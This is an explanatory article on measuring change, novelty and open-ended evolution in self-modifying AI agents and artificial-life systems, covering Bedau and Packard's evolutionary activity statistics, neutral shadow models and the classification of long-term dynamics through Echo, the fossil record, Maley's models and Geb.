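# Measuring open-ended novelty and unanticipated change in evolving and continually learning AI systems

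## Novelty, change and open-endedness in AI systems

Most AI systems stop changing once their developers finish training them, but some continue to change. A coding program may rewrite its own source code, a group of language-model agents may build up a store of documents that outlasts its members, and a neural network may keep learning from the data it receives. Researchers call such a process open-ended if it keeps producing new forms without settling into a fixed state or a cycle. The idea and many of the methods for measuring it come from artificial life, the field that builds evolving systems in software, chemistry or hardware. These methods mainly track which parts of a system appear, how long they last and when they disappear.

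Suppose a coding agent has four tools and solves 20 of the 100 tasks in a benchmark. After editing its own code fifty times, it again has four tools and solves 20 tasks, but all four tools are new. How much change should a measure record?

The example is invented, but the logs of a real system resemble it. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a program in which coding agents rewrite their own code and are then tested on a benchmark. Rong He (2026) reanalyzed its public logs in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*. In one run, every working new version replaced the last, whatever it scored. The agent initially solved 20% of its tasks, which came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. Over 80 iterations it never got above 23.3%. Those scores don't show how much the agent's tools changed along the way, but figures from DGM's main run suggest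 how much can change while the total barely moves. Out of 58 tasks, a typical edit there fixed about 7 and broke about 6, so about 13 outcomes changed for a net gain of about one task. Some of those changes must be noise, because the experimenters scored each agent only once.

One difficulty is that most of the tests in use were built to measure coding competence rather than change in the agent, as the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) observes. A flat score can also hide improvement if the test gets harder. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), Li, Wu and colleagues let agents that write machine-checked mathematical proofs evolve alongside their own benchmark, which replaced mastered problems with new and often harder ones. Over 15 generations the estimated difficulty rose from 1.00 to 3.17, so an agent with the same raw score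 at the end as at the start would have received about three times the difficulty-adjusted score. On a fixed set of held-out problems, the solve rate rose from 12.7% to 45.1%.

### Variation, inheritance, selection and drift

Evolution needs variation, meaning offspring that differ from their parents. In Avida, a platform where small self-copying programs compete for space, the differences come from copying errors. In DGM, they come from a language model that edits an agent's code.

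Inheritance means that offspring resemble their parents, so a change can outlast the individual in which it arose. A DGM child starts as a copy of its parent's code. Rong He found that, on average, about 65% of the difference in score between two parents persisted between their respective offspring.

Selection occurs when some variants leave more descendants because of their traits. Avida's programs overwrite other programs with copies of themselves, which favors those that copy quickly. DGM picks parents roughly in proportion to their benchmark scores and gives less weight to those that already have many children.

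Drift is change due to chance. In any finite population, some lineages (an individual and its descendants) die out and others take over even when none has an advantage, and a log of appearances and disappearances still shows a lot of activity.

Rong He simulated DGM with undirected edits, some of which raised the true score and others lowered it, with no effect on average. With DGM's rules for choosing parents and admitting agents, the best score reached a median of 0.51, compared with 0.50 in the real run. Without the archive and without selection on score, it reached 0.24, compared with 0.23. The simulation's settings came from the same runs, so the match shows only that selection over undirected edits is enough to produce the rise, and other explanations remain possible.

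### Three kinds of changing system

An archive is the stored set of earlier agents or artifacts from which an evolving system draws parents. An artifact is anything the system produces that an observer can inspect. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started its archive with a single agent, which had one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing whole files. In each iteration, a parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The underlying language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench experiment) and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed. Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the design by making the procedure that generates modifications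 editable as well.

Archives make births easier to count than deaths. The archive in *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), which builds on the hyperagent design, is a tree that holds every agent with its score and parent, so it records every birth. But no agent in it dies, because earlier agents stay available as parents. An investigator has to define death some other way, for instance as a tool's absence from all recent agents.

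In the simulated world of *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents move about a grid, gather and exchange energy, talk, reproduce and die. They also write texts, which remain on the grid after the writer dies and which later agents can read and modify. The documents therefore have lineages, as the agents do. Language models in such simulations usually have frozen parameters, so anything that accumulates must do so outside the parameters. A separate language model, the "AI Anthropologist", reads the logs without affecting events. Based on its analysis, *TerraLingua* reports branching lineages of documents, which the paper describes as consistent with cumulative culture.

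Continual learning trains a single network on a changing stream of data or tasks, with no final training phase. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving agents, separates methods that update the model's parameters from methods that update the scaffold around it, meaning its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. It describes parameter updates as slower and more stable, and scaffold updates as faster and easier to reverse. Changes to a scaffold are easier to measure because its parts have names, so a programmer can list the tools before and after an edit. A network that keeps learning has no offspring, and its changes are spread across many unlabeled parameters. Applying the methods of artificial life to such a network remains a proposal until someone decides what counts as being born in it, perhaps an ability or a group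 of units, because nothing can be counted before then.

### Changed, novel, unanticipated, meaningful

Reports on these systems tend to conflate four properties. Something has changed if it differs from its previous state. It is novel if it has never occurred before in the system, unanticipated if a stated observer (a person, a model or an algorithm) gave it a low probability beforehand, and meaningful if it matters for a stated purpose. Each claim needs its own evidence: the previous state for change, the system's whole history for novelty, a forecast for unanticipated events, and a purpose with some way of testing for it for meaningfulness.

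A population can change without producing anything novel. If it switches between two forms as its environment alternates between two conditions, it changes at every switch but produces nothing new after the first cycle. *The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar et al., 2018) defines separate measures of change and novelty so that such cycles count only as change.

Novelty without surprise is just as easy to produce. *Open-Ended Evolution* (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, 2016) summarizes a 2015 workshop in York where Alastair Channon gave the example of bit strings evolving in an environment that favors longer strings. Each record length is new to the system, but anyone who knows the rule can predict it. They can't predict the exact bits, so whether a new string is surprising depends on what the observer has to predict. DGM probably provides an example from AI. Early in one run, three different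 failures all led to the same proposal, to let the editor change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. A programmer who knew the starting agent might well have guessed this. But without a forecast recorded before the run, calling the proposal expected or unexpected is a judgment made in hindsight.

A change can be unanticipated without being meaningful. For example, an edit might insert a comment of twenty random letters into an agent's code. An observer who thinks all such strings equally likely gives this one a probability of about 1 in 2 × 10²⁸, but the edit does not change the agent's behavior. Low probability alone is easy to achieve, because any source of randomness can produce improbable changes indefinitely.

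However, a change can be meaningful without being surprising or novel, so the four properties are not successive levels. In one of Rong He's experiments, the instructions of a small language model contained a planted rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, which helped to cut its accuracy on arithmetic from 80% to 27%. Five revisions restricted the rule after a failure was traced to it, and each repaired at least half of the failures the rule had caused. These repairs were meaningful for answering correctly, but they were not surprising, because the experiment was set up to look for them. A meaningful change also need not be novel, since an agent may recover an ability it had lost.

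The significance of a change can also take time to become clear. *Organon* (2026) describes agents for scientific search that revise their own search procedure. On the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible, an agent went 35 attempts without improving its best result. It found a better one after it began to set the computing time for each follow-up attempt according to the parent attempt's budget. The order of events in one run is weak evidence that the revision caused the improvement, but it shows why an observer looking at the score during a plateau would struggle to tell which changes matter.

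Whether something counts as novel depends on how the observer describes it and what came before. Wolfgang Banzhaf argued at the York workshop that novelty exists only relative to a model of the system. He distinguished variation, which fits within the model, from innovation, which requires a change to the model, and emergence, which requires a change to the kinds of thing a model may contain. An agent that alters a setting in its search tool has produced variation. Its first tool for consulting other agents might be an innovation if the observer's model did not include consultation. An observer whose model did include it would call the same tool variation.

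### The hallmarks of open-ended evolution

Definitions of open-endedness differ in what they require beyond a process that does not settle. Taylor and colleagues define it loosely as the capacity to produce a continual stream of novel organisms. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) also requires that diversity or complexity have no intrinsic upper bound. *TerraLingua* requires that the system retain its innovations and build on them, which a generator of random comments would not do.

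Researchers have had more success agreeing on signs to look for. Dolson and colleagues list five: continuing change, continuing novelty, growing complexity, growing diversity, and transitions to new kinds of individual, in which formerly separate organisms combine into one. They arrange these in a hierarchy. Novelty requires change, complexity and diversity need a supply of novel members to keep growing, and a new kind of individual typically arises from ancestors that are already complex and diverse.

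Not everyone accepts the whole list. Channon questioned whether growing complexity belongs on it, since a definition that includes complexity makes it impossible to ask whether open-ended evolution causes complexity. David Ackley held that transitions matter most, but concluded that a finite system must eventually run out of transitions because each one leaves fewer and larger individuals. The participants settled on pluralism, the view that there are several kinds of open-ended evolution and that researchers should say which one they mean.

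These hallmarks come from work on organisms and artificial life, so an AI system that seems to show one should be checked against the definition. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), for example, the designers chose a group of agents as the unit that evolves. This resembles a transition to a new kind of individual, but a transition in the biological sense would require agents that once reproduced separately to evolve into parts that can no longer reproduce on their own.

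Researchers disagree about whether open-endedness as a whole can be measured. Skeptics argue that an open-ended system will eventually move outside any description of its behavior, and so outside any measure based on that description. *TerraLingua* similarly objects that most definitions require researchers to fix the entities and dimensions of analysis in advance. Dolson and colleagues partly agree, noting that it is fairly easy to build a system that an existing classification puts in its most open-ended class but that few people would find impressive. They propose treating open-endedness as a matter of degree and measuring each hallmark separately. This approach seems more defensible, provided nobody treats the separate results as a measure of open-endedness as a whole.

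### How a count-based measure works

In measures that rely on counting, the investigator first chooses a component, the unit whose appearance, persistence and disappearance the log will record. For the invented coding agent, the component is a tool; in other systems it might be a genotype, a skill or a document. This choice limits what the measure can detect. Ackley objected that fixing the components beforehand makes it impossible to detect a transition, because the new individual is not among them.

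The investigator next records which tools appear and disappear. Suppose that twelve new tools appear over the fifty edits, and that the four original tools and eight of the new ones disappear. That leaves four tools, the same number as at the start. The investigator also needs a rule for identity, since a tool with one altered line could count as the old tool or as a new one.

Many new forms vanish almost at once, and counting them all would reward a system for making mistakes. A persistence filter removes this noise by counting only forms that still have descendants a set number of generations later. If a tool or a modified version of it must still be present five edits after it first appeared, perhaps six of the twelve pass: the four survivors and two others that lasted for a while. The filter delays measurement, because tools that first appeared in the last five edits can't be classified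 yet.

The older filter is a neutral shadow, a control run that copies the births, deaths and mutation rate of the real run but selects at random. The DGM run in which each working agent replaced the last is close to such a control because it removed selection on score, but it also removed the archive and did not copy the main run's births and deaths.

The investigator computes a statistic from the filtered record. It may be the number of lasting new tools, here six, or evolutionary activity, a running count of how long each component has existed or been used. The MODES toolbox of Dolson and colleagues computes separate figures for change, novelty, complexity and diversity, while observer-based definitions replace the count with a test of what an observer can predict. A sensible report on the coding agent would give the complete turnover of tools, the six lasting additions and the unchanged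 score as separate findings.

If five of the six lasting tools arrived in the first twenty-five edits and one in the next twenty-five, innovation appears to be slowing, though six events are too few to say so with confidence. A longer run would help, but Taylor and colleagues point out that no finite run can establish that a quantity is unbounded. An investigator can say that it kept rising up to a given time, or that a curve without an upper limit fits the data best.

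## Counting how long components persist

A new component that helps its carriers should last longer than one that doesn't. *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life* (Bedau and Packard, 1992) builds a measure on this idea by attaching a counter to each component of a simulated population. The counters do not affect the simulation.

Bedau and Packard's organisms, called strategic bugs, searched for food on a grid of 128 by 128 sites. Each bug had a table of 1,024 rules, each pairing something the bug might sense with a move. Bedau and Packard treated every rule as a gene and gave it a counter that rose by one each time the bug followed the rule. Offspring inherited the counters with the rules, so a counter totaled a rule's use along a lineage until a mutation changed the rule and reset the counter to zero.

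Bedau and Packard counted use because a gene can persist in a population without doing anything. Moving uses up a bug's food, so a rule that bugs keep following would disappear unless it brought in more food than it used. Most new rules vanished after little use. The rest formed activity waves, groups of genes whose counters climb together and show up as rising streaks on a plot of usage against time. To measure the waves, they picked a threshold that most useless genes never reach (75 uses in the run they reported) and recorded the share of genes passing it at each moment. This original measure registers when genes pass the threshold but not when their lineage later dies out.

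Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997) wanted statistics that would work on simulations and also on fossils, which show when a group of organisms lived but not how often it used a gene. In *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, they therefore raise a component's counter by one at every time step in which the component exists, so the counter gives its age. However, a useless component's counter then rises as fast as a vital one's. Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* reduces this problem by treating a component as existing only while the system uses it, so a gene that an organism carries but doesn't express gains nothing. *Quantifying the Extent and Intensity of Adaptive Evolution* (Bedau, 1999) lists another option alongside age and use, which is to raise the counter by the component's concentration in the population. For an AI agent's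 skills, the corresponding choice would be between counting the steps a skill stays in the agent's library and counting the tasks in which the agent calls it.

### The formulas

With age as the measure of activity, the counter of component i at time t is

aᵢ(t) = the number of time steps up to t in which i has existed, if i exists at t, and 0 otherwise.

Diversity is the number of components present:

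D(t) = #{i : aᵢ(t) > 0}

It detects how many different components the system sustains at once, and carries no information about how long any of them has lasted.

Total activity, also called cumulative activity, is the sum of the counters:

A_cum(t) = Σᵢ aᵢ(t)

Bedau and Packard's successors use it to detect how much lasting structure a system has built up. Dividing it by diversity gives mean activity, which with this counter is simply the average age of the components present:

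Ā_cum(t) = A_cum(t) / D(t)

Total activity is therefore diversity multiplied by average age, and it can rise because a system has more components or older ones. Average age helps to tell these cases apart. A high mutation rate, for instance, produces many components that soon disappear, so diversity is high and average age is low.

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, added new activity, which adds up only the counters that fall within a window from a₀ to a₁:

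A_new(t) = (1 / D(t)) × Σ aᵢ(t), over all components with a₀ ≤ aᵢ(t) ≤ a₁

The lower limit a₀ excludes components too young for their survival to be evidence of usefulness, and the upper limit a₁ excludes those that proved useful long ago. The remaining components should reflect the rate at which new components are proving useful.

In Bedau's terms, total and mean activity measure the extent of adaptive evolution, and new activity measures its intensity. If a set of good components persists forever and nothing joins it, the extent keeps growing while the intensity falls to zero. The extent can also remain low while the intensity stays positive, when useful components keep arriving but are soon replaced.

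The 1998 definitions contain a small inconsistency that matters when reimplementing the statistics. Bedau and colleagues define A_new as a sum over the ages of the components in the window, but they also give a continuous version that counts the components. In a narrow window the two versions differ by a nearly constant factor, so they agree on whether new activity is positive, but their values are not comparable.

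### A worked example with four skills

Suppose an agent's library contains skill A from step 1 to step 6, skill B at steps 1 and 2, skill C from step 3 to step 6, and skill D at step 5 only. Each skill gains one unit of activity for every step in which it exists, and the window for new activity runs from 3 to 4 units.

| Step | Counters | Diversity | Total activity | Mean activity | New activity |
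|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 1, B 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A 2, B 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | A 3, C 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | A 4, C 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | A 5, C 3, D 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | A 6, C 4 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

Between steps 5 and 6, diversity falls from 3 to 2 and mean activity rises from 3 to 5. Part of the rise comes from skills A and C growing older, and the rest comes from the loss of skill D. Had D survived, the counters at step 6 would have been 6, 4 and 2, with a mean of 4, so losing D raised the mean from 4 to 5.

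Mean activity also rises whenever a component younger than the average disappears. If an agent deleted all its recent skills, its mean activity would rise at once, although its total activity would fall. A report that gives the mean should therefore also give diversity and total activity.

New activity doubles from 1 to 2 over the same step, although no skill has entered the window. Skill C was already in the window at step 5, with a counter of 3. At step 6 its counter is 4, and the sum is divided by two skills instead of three because skill D is no longer present. With skill D, new activity would have been 4/3. A component contributes to A_new at every step it spends in the window, so a single success can produce several positive values.

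If nothing else changes, skills A and C reach 7 and 5 at step 7. The window is then empty, so new activity drops to zero. Mean activity rises to 6 and keeps rising by one unit per step while the library stays the same, so the mean can rise even during complete stagnation.

These results depend on setting a counter to zero when its component disappears. The 1997 definition includes this rule, but the formula printed in 1998 omits it. The 1998 paper still needs the rule, because it defines diversity as the number of components present. Without the rule, all four skills would still be counted at step 6, with counters of 6, 2, 4 and 1, and the mean would be 3.25.

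Conventions differ on whether a skill that returns after an absence keeps its old count. Under the 1997 formula, skill B would come back at step 6 with a counter of 3, because the formula adds up every step in which the skill has existed. In Bedau and Packard's original scheme, a mutation that recreated an old gene started a new count. An investigator whose agent can restore deleted skills from a backup has to choose between the two.

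### The neutral shadow

The example does not show that skills A and C lasted because they were useful. Some components will last a long time by luck, and how long depends on the system. Rechtsteiner and Bedau (1999), in *A Generic Neutral Model for Quantitative Comparison of Genotypic Evolutionary Activity*, measured this in simulations without selection, with at least ten runs at each mutation rate. Mean activity was roughly inversely proportional to the mutation rate, so lowering the rate tenfold made the average genotype about ten times older. When genotypes replace one another by drift, each lasts until a successor arises and spreads, and at low mutation rates most of that time passes before the successor arises.

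A raw activity figure is therefore hard to interpret by itself. The neutral shadow supplies a baseline for a particular run. In the 1998 version, a shadow creature has only a genotype label and the times of its birth, reproductions and death. It has no location, eats nothing and never interacts with other creatures.

The shadow follows the real run event by event, with the same mutation rate. When a creature is born in the real run, a randomly chosen shadow creature has a child, which inherits its parent's label unless a mutation gives it a new one. When a creature dies in the real run, a randomly chosen shadow creature dies too. A genotype can still spread or last in the shadow, but only by chance.

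Bedau and colleagues used the shadow to decide where to place the window for new activity. They pooled the counter readings from all time steps and plotted how common each value was in the real run and in the shadow. Selection removes poor genotypes early and preserves good ones, so the real run has proportionally fewer low readings and more high ones than the shadow. The two curves cross at an activity value a′, where a reading is equally likely to come from either run. Luck is the more likely explanation for a component's survival until its reading passes a′, after which usefulness is more likely. If the curves cross more than once, a′ is the lowest crossing.

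They then placed a narrow window around the crossing:

a₀ = a′ − 0.05 × (a_max − a′)

a₁ = a′ + 0.05 × (a_max − a′)

Here a_max is the highest activity in either run. In one run of the Echo simulation, the curves crossed at 210,000, and the window extended from 170,000 to 250,000.

Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* gives a simpler example of the crossing, from a small model with ages plotted from only 1 to 10 steps. The curves for the model and its shadow crossed just before 5, so Maley set a₀ to 5. But the curves lay close together, which he attributed to the model's selection for genotypes that differed from their neighbors. When a system rewards constant replacement, a statistic based on age can make it look almost neutral, even if selection is strong.

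The rule also assumes that typical ages stay much the same during a run. In Geb, a simulated world whose agents fight and reproduce, they changed. In *Passing the ALife test*, Channon found a crossing at about 142,000, but by the end of the run readings of that size were common in the shadow too, so he raised the window to 280,000–320,000. In the last million steps, less than 3.5% of the shadow's activity lay above the window's lower edge, while about 27% of the real run's readings lay above its upper edge. This choice seems reasonable, but it involved judgment that the crossing rule was meant to avoid.

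Bedau and colleagues also subtracted the shadow's mean activity and new activity from those of the real run, and counted only a clear excess as evidence of adaptation. If the difference was negligible or negative, they took the run's adaptive activity to be zero, because random selection with the same births and deaths had produced just as much activity.

Results from the two models in the 1997 comparison suggest that this contrast detects selection. One model was a simpler version of the bugs, and the other was Evita, in which small self-copying programs compete for space on a grid of 40 by 40 sites. The neutral versions had negligible total and mean activity compared with the real models, but considerably higher diversity.

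However, most of Evita's significant improvements in copying speed came at the very beginning of the run. After that, equally good genotypes replaced one another by drift, and activity continued to peak. These genotypes outlasted those in the neutral version because they were good at copying themselves. Activity above the neutral baseline is therefore evidence that a system retains good components, but not that it keeps improving.

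Channon's more basic objection was that the shadow drifts away from the run it is supposed to match. After long evolution, the real population probably clusters around a few successful designs, so a mutation is more likely to produce another successful component there than in the scattered shadow population. The shadow then no longer shows what random selection would have done to the real population. Channon proposed resetting the shadow to the real population's state at regular intervals.

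Each new system also needs its own shadow, and Rechtsteiner and Bedau found it difficult to compare shadows of different systems meaningfully. They proposed a generic neutral model that needs only the population size, the reproduction rate, the mutation rate, the number of gene positions and the number of variants at each position. It closely matched the purpose-built shadows of the two versions of the bugs model they tested. They also noted that no component can be older than the run, which distorts comparisons at low mutation rates, where genotypes would otherwise last longest.

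Applying the shadow to self-modifying AI agents would take little extra computation. Its creatures are only labels, so an investigator would need a log of births, deaths and edits but no further calls to a language model. But agents in an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's never die. If every edit also creates a new genotype, an agent's age depends only on when it was born, and the shadow copies those birth times. Subtracting the shadow's results from the real system's would then give zero, however well the system chose parents. For the shadow to be informative, the investigator would have to track tools instead of agents and also randomize which tools survive.

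### Three classes of long-term behavior

Bedau and colleagues used these statistics to sort evolving systems into three classes. The table shows activity values after subtracting the shadow's activity, except for the fossil record, which has no shadow.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | all of Echo's shadows; Echo at some settings |
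| 2: bounded adaptive activity | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo at other settings |
| 3: unbounded adaptive activity | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

Bedau and colleagues call a statistic unbounded if its highest value so far keeps growing at least in proportion to time. In class 3, the average age of components levels off but their number keeps growing, so total activity also grows. Channon later added variants of class 3 in which mean activity is unbounded. Other combinations are possible, and some systems appeared to show them, but Bedau and colleagues report that every system they examined fell into one of the three classes once they had run it long enough and compared it with a suitable neutral model.

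Every shadow belongs to class 1 almost by construction. A shadow and its own shadow would look alike, so subtracting one from the other would leave nothing. The diversity of Echo's shadows was also bounded, because the diversity of Echo itself was bounded.

### Echo

John Holland designed Echo to show how natural selection can create complex structures. Its agents carry chromosomes written in letters that stand for resources, and matches between these letters determine which agents fight, trade or mate. An agent reproduces once it has gathered enough resources to copy its chromosome. A chromosome's success depends on the environment and on the other agents, rather than on criteria specified in advance. This made Echo a promising candidate for open-ended evolution.

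Bedau and colleagues varied three settings over their entire workable range: the mutation rate at each chromosome position (0 to 1), the probability that nearby agents interact (0 to 1), and a metabolic tax that drains an agent's resources (0 to 0.45).

With a mutation rate near zero, Echo fell into class 1. It almost always contained a single genotype, whose age rose by one unit per step. The shadow also contained a single genotype that aged at the same rate, so the difference between the two was zero. Without the shadow, the rising age would have looked like steadily growing success.

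Echo also fell into class 1 when its mutation rate was near one, but for a different reason. Almost every child differed from its parent, so a useful genotype could not spread. The activity distributions of Echo and its shadow were nearly identical, which pushed their crossing point so high that new activity was close to zero.

A very low interaction probability combined with a very low tax also led to class 1, whatever the mutation rate. In a typical run with a mutation rate of 0.01, an interaction probability of 0.05 and a tax of 0.01, new activity was zero and mean activity was about the same as in the shadow.

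Echo reached class 2 when the mutation rate was between 0.0001 and 0.1, the interaction probability between 0.5 and 1.0, and the tax between 0.15 and 0.4. In an example with an interaction probability of 0.85 and a tax of 0.15, new and mean activity were both well above the shadow's. The mutation rate was 0.01, as in the class 1 run, so the difference between the two runs came from the interaction probability and the tax.

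These ranges leave some combinations unassigned, such as an interaction probability of 0.3 with an intermediate mutation rate. But diversity was bounded in every run Bedau and colleagues observed, which ruled out class 3.

### The fossil record

For the history of life, Bedau and colleagues used taxonomic families, which are groups of related genera, as the components. They chose families over species because the data on families are much more complete. They used two existing collections of fossil data. Benton's covers 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life, and Sepkoski's covers 3,358 families of marine animals. Both give the geological stages in which each family first and last appears. Stages vary greatly in length, so Bedau and colleagues converted them to millions of years. They started with the Cambrian period because earlier fossils are scarce.

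In both collections, diversity was unbounded, new activity was positive and mean activity was bounded, which put the fossil record in class 3. In the 1997 analysis of the same data, diversity and total activity rose faster than linearly over the long term, despite mass extinctions. Mean activity rose roughly linearly into the Permian and then showed no trend, so the later growth in total activity came mainly from the growing number of families.

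That makes the result sensitive to how well fossils represent different periods. Bedau and colleagues warned about a well-known sampling bias called the pull of the present, which arises because recent fossils are more numerous than old ones. This bias could make diversity appear to grow even if the true number of families were constant, and growing diversity distinguishes class 3 from class 2. They left it to later work to establish to what extent a more rigorous analysis would support the classification.

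The comparison with Echo is also uneven because Echo had to exceed its neutral shadow, a test not applied to the fossil record. Bedau and colleagues argued that a badly adapted family would probably die out before leaving any fossils. They therefore measured new activity at the bottom of the age distribution, counting each family as soon as it appeared. This argument is plausible for badly adapted families, but it gives less reason to think the record excludes families that were no better than their competitors and lasted through luck. A neutral shadow would test for that possibility.

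Even if the fossil trend is real, it may not last. Bedau and colleagues noted in 1997 that total activity in the fossil record looked like the early part of a run of the bugs model, before activity settled down. The biosphere might be in a very long initial phase of growth. Maley similarly argues that the Earth's supply of matter and energy must limit diversity, and that life is probably nowhere near that limit. In that case, the comparison is between a system that is still growing and simulations that have already filled their worlds.

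Bedau and colleagues preferred another explanation, that organisms create new niches for one another and the organisms that fill those niches create still more. They were confident that more space and time would not change the shape of the activity curves for Evita and the bugs, though they based this partly on observations they did not report. By 1998 they suspected that no existing artificial system belonged in class 3, and they ranked building one that did among the highest priorities of artificial life.

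## Testing whether innovation continues without limit

Bedau and colleagues put the fossil record in class 3 because its diversity seemed to be growing without limit, although the data end at the present. Anyone who claims unbounded innovation has to extrapolate in this way. Bedau and colleagues gave the claim an exact meaning. A statistic f is unbounded if and only if

lim (t → ∞) sup f(t) / t > 0

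where sup f(t) is the highest value f has reached by time t. A statistic that rises by 2 every 100 steps passes, with a limit of 0.02. One that levels off at 50 fails, because 50/t shrinks to zero.

Square-root growth also fails the criterion, although it never stops. The function √t reaches 100 at step 10,000 and 1,000 at step 1,000,000, and it eventually exceeds any number, so mathematicians would ordinarily call it unbounded. But √t divided by t is 1/√t, which falls from 0.01 to 0.001 between those two steps and tends to zero. A system whose growth keeps slowing in this way therefore fails just as one that has stopped growing does. Researchers who claim unbounded growth need to state which definition they are using.

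The criterion is especially demanding for mean activity. If the counter measures age, each component gains at most one unit per step, so the mean cannot grow faster than t. A system passes only if the average age of its components keeps reaching some fixed fraction of the length of the run.

Bedau and colleagues call a statistic "positive" if its average over the whole run tends to a value above zero. If a system's successful innovations came at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, they would never stop, but its new activity would not count as positive.

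Both definitions refer to a limit, which no finite run can reach. After 1,000 steps, even a statistic that stays at 50 gives a ratio of 0.05, although the ratio's limit is zero. An investigator can check whether the ratio is settling or still falling, but a statistic that has risen steadily may stop rising just after the run ends.

### Fitting curves with and without a ceiling

Another approach is to fit two formulas to the same measurements, one with a ceiling and one without, and see which fits better. Dolson and colleagues cite the example of the long-term evolution experiment, in which 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* have evolved separately for more than 60,000 generations. According to the analyses they cite, an unbounded power law describes the bacteria's fitness best.

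Over long periods, a power law grows like tᵏ, where k is fixed. Dividing by t gives tᵏ⁻¹, which has a positive limit only if k is at least 1. For k to be that large, the bacteria would have to gain at least as much fitness in each later block of 10,000 generations as in the first. Their gains have shrunk over time, so k is below 1 and the fitted curve fails the 1998 criterion. The two approaches give different answers for the same bacteria because they define unbounded growth differently.

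A good fit also doesn't rule out a ceiling. For example, the invented curves √t and 150t/(t + 5,000) both rise from 50 at step 2,500 to 100 at step 10,000, and they differ by at most about 6% between those steps. A few noisy measurements could not distinguish them. Yet by step 1,000,000 the first reaches 1,000, while the second never exceeds 150. A longer run would separate these two curves, but another curve with a higher ceiling would fit the longer run too.

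### Maley's toy models

In 1999, Maley built a series of deliberately simple models to see what it would take to pass the test. He expected physical limits to cap diversity eventually, so he required diversity to grow only up to that point and stopped his models before their worlds filled up.

Each world was a 256 by 256 grid of niches, and each species had a 32-bit genotype. In the first model, species spread into empty neighboring niches and mutated each time they spread. Diversity kept growing, but the model had no selection, so its components lasted exactly as long as those in its neutral shadow. The second model favored species that differed from their neighbors. Diversity and mean activity grew, but new activity seemed to be declining toward zero.

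In the third model, the species were parasites, and each niche held a host with a fixed pattern of 32 bits. Parasites that matched more bits were fitter. A new parasite could displace a neighbor if it matched the neighbor's host at least as well, and it was less likely to invade a host that no parasite had used before. Averaged over 50 runs, diversity, mean activity and new activity all rose, and Maley called this the first known artificial system with unbounded evolutionary activity. In the fourth model, the hosts also evolved, and their fitness depended on mismatching the parasites. In this model, mean activity leveled off while new activity stayed positive, as in the fossil record.

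Maley thought nobody would accept the third model as open-ended, and concluded that the definition must leave something out. He faulted the model because its niches were imposed from outside, when they should arise from the organisms themselves, and because nothing it produced would ever surprise anyone. He also expected many existing artificial-life models to pass if researchers examined them only while the models were growing.

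Channon disputes that the models passed. The third had less new activity than its shadow, and Maley relied on the two curves crossing later. The fourth had lower mean activity than its shadow. Bedau and colleagues count activity as adaptive only if it clearly exceeds the shadow's, so Channon's objection seems correct. But Maley's doubts about the definition don't depend on whether these models passed, because the definition wouldn't exclude an equally simple model whose activity did exceed its shadow's.

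### Geb

Channon's own candidate was Geb, whose agents live on a 20-by-20 grid with room for one agent per square. Each agent has a small neural network that takes input from the networks of nearby agents. The network controls reproducing with the agent in front, killing it, turning left, turning right and moving forward. The agent's genome, a string of bits, encodes rules for growing the network.

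Geb has no fitness function. A genome spreads or disappears depending on what agents do to one another, so selection changes as the agents evolve. In every run, agents of the first dominant species turned in circles while trying to mate and kill. Rivals then appeared that could turn to face them and attack.

Channon chose the growth rules as components because many mutations alter a genome without affecting the agent. He counted a rule only if an agent's development would use it, and he ignored the parts of each rule that often mutate without effect. Geb allowed at most 20 neurons per agent and 400 agents, so the number of different rules had to level off. Geb could therefore pass the test only if the average age of its rules kept growing.

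Channon ran Geb 20 times. The typical run he reports lasted six million steps and included more than 580 million births. Total and mean activity rose much faster than in the shadow, and new activity was positive, so Geb became the first self-contained artificial system to pass the test. Three runs turned out differently. In two, the population almost died out. In the third, a harmful mutation seems to have spread through the only species, whose members stopped reproducing. Channon blamed the small population, which had room for only one or two species at a time.

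Channon then criticized the test for letting the shadow drift away from the real population and for using mean activity, which grows forever if diversity is bounded and a single component never disappears. He proposed the median instead, because it reflects a typical component. In Geb, median activity rose in both the real run and the shadow. Channon first reported that the difference between them appeared bounded, and later that it allowed no firm conclusion. He did not trust this result or Geb's original pass on the test, because both relied on the drifting shadow.

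In 2003, Channon, in *Improving and still passing the ALife test*, repeated the test with a corrected shadow. As Channon explains in a fuller account from 2006, he reset the shadow every 1,000 steps to match the real population and its activity counters. He then corrected each component's counter separately:

aᵢᴺ(t) = the sum, up to t, of (1 if i exists in the real run) − (1 if i exists in the shadow)

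A component's counter is zero whenever the component is absent from the real run. The counter rises by one when the component survives in the real run but not in the shadow, falls by one in the opposite case, and stays the same when the component survives in both. The total therefore measures how much more often the component survived than it would have by chance.

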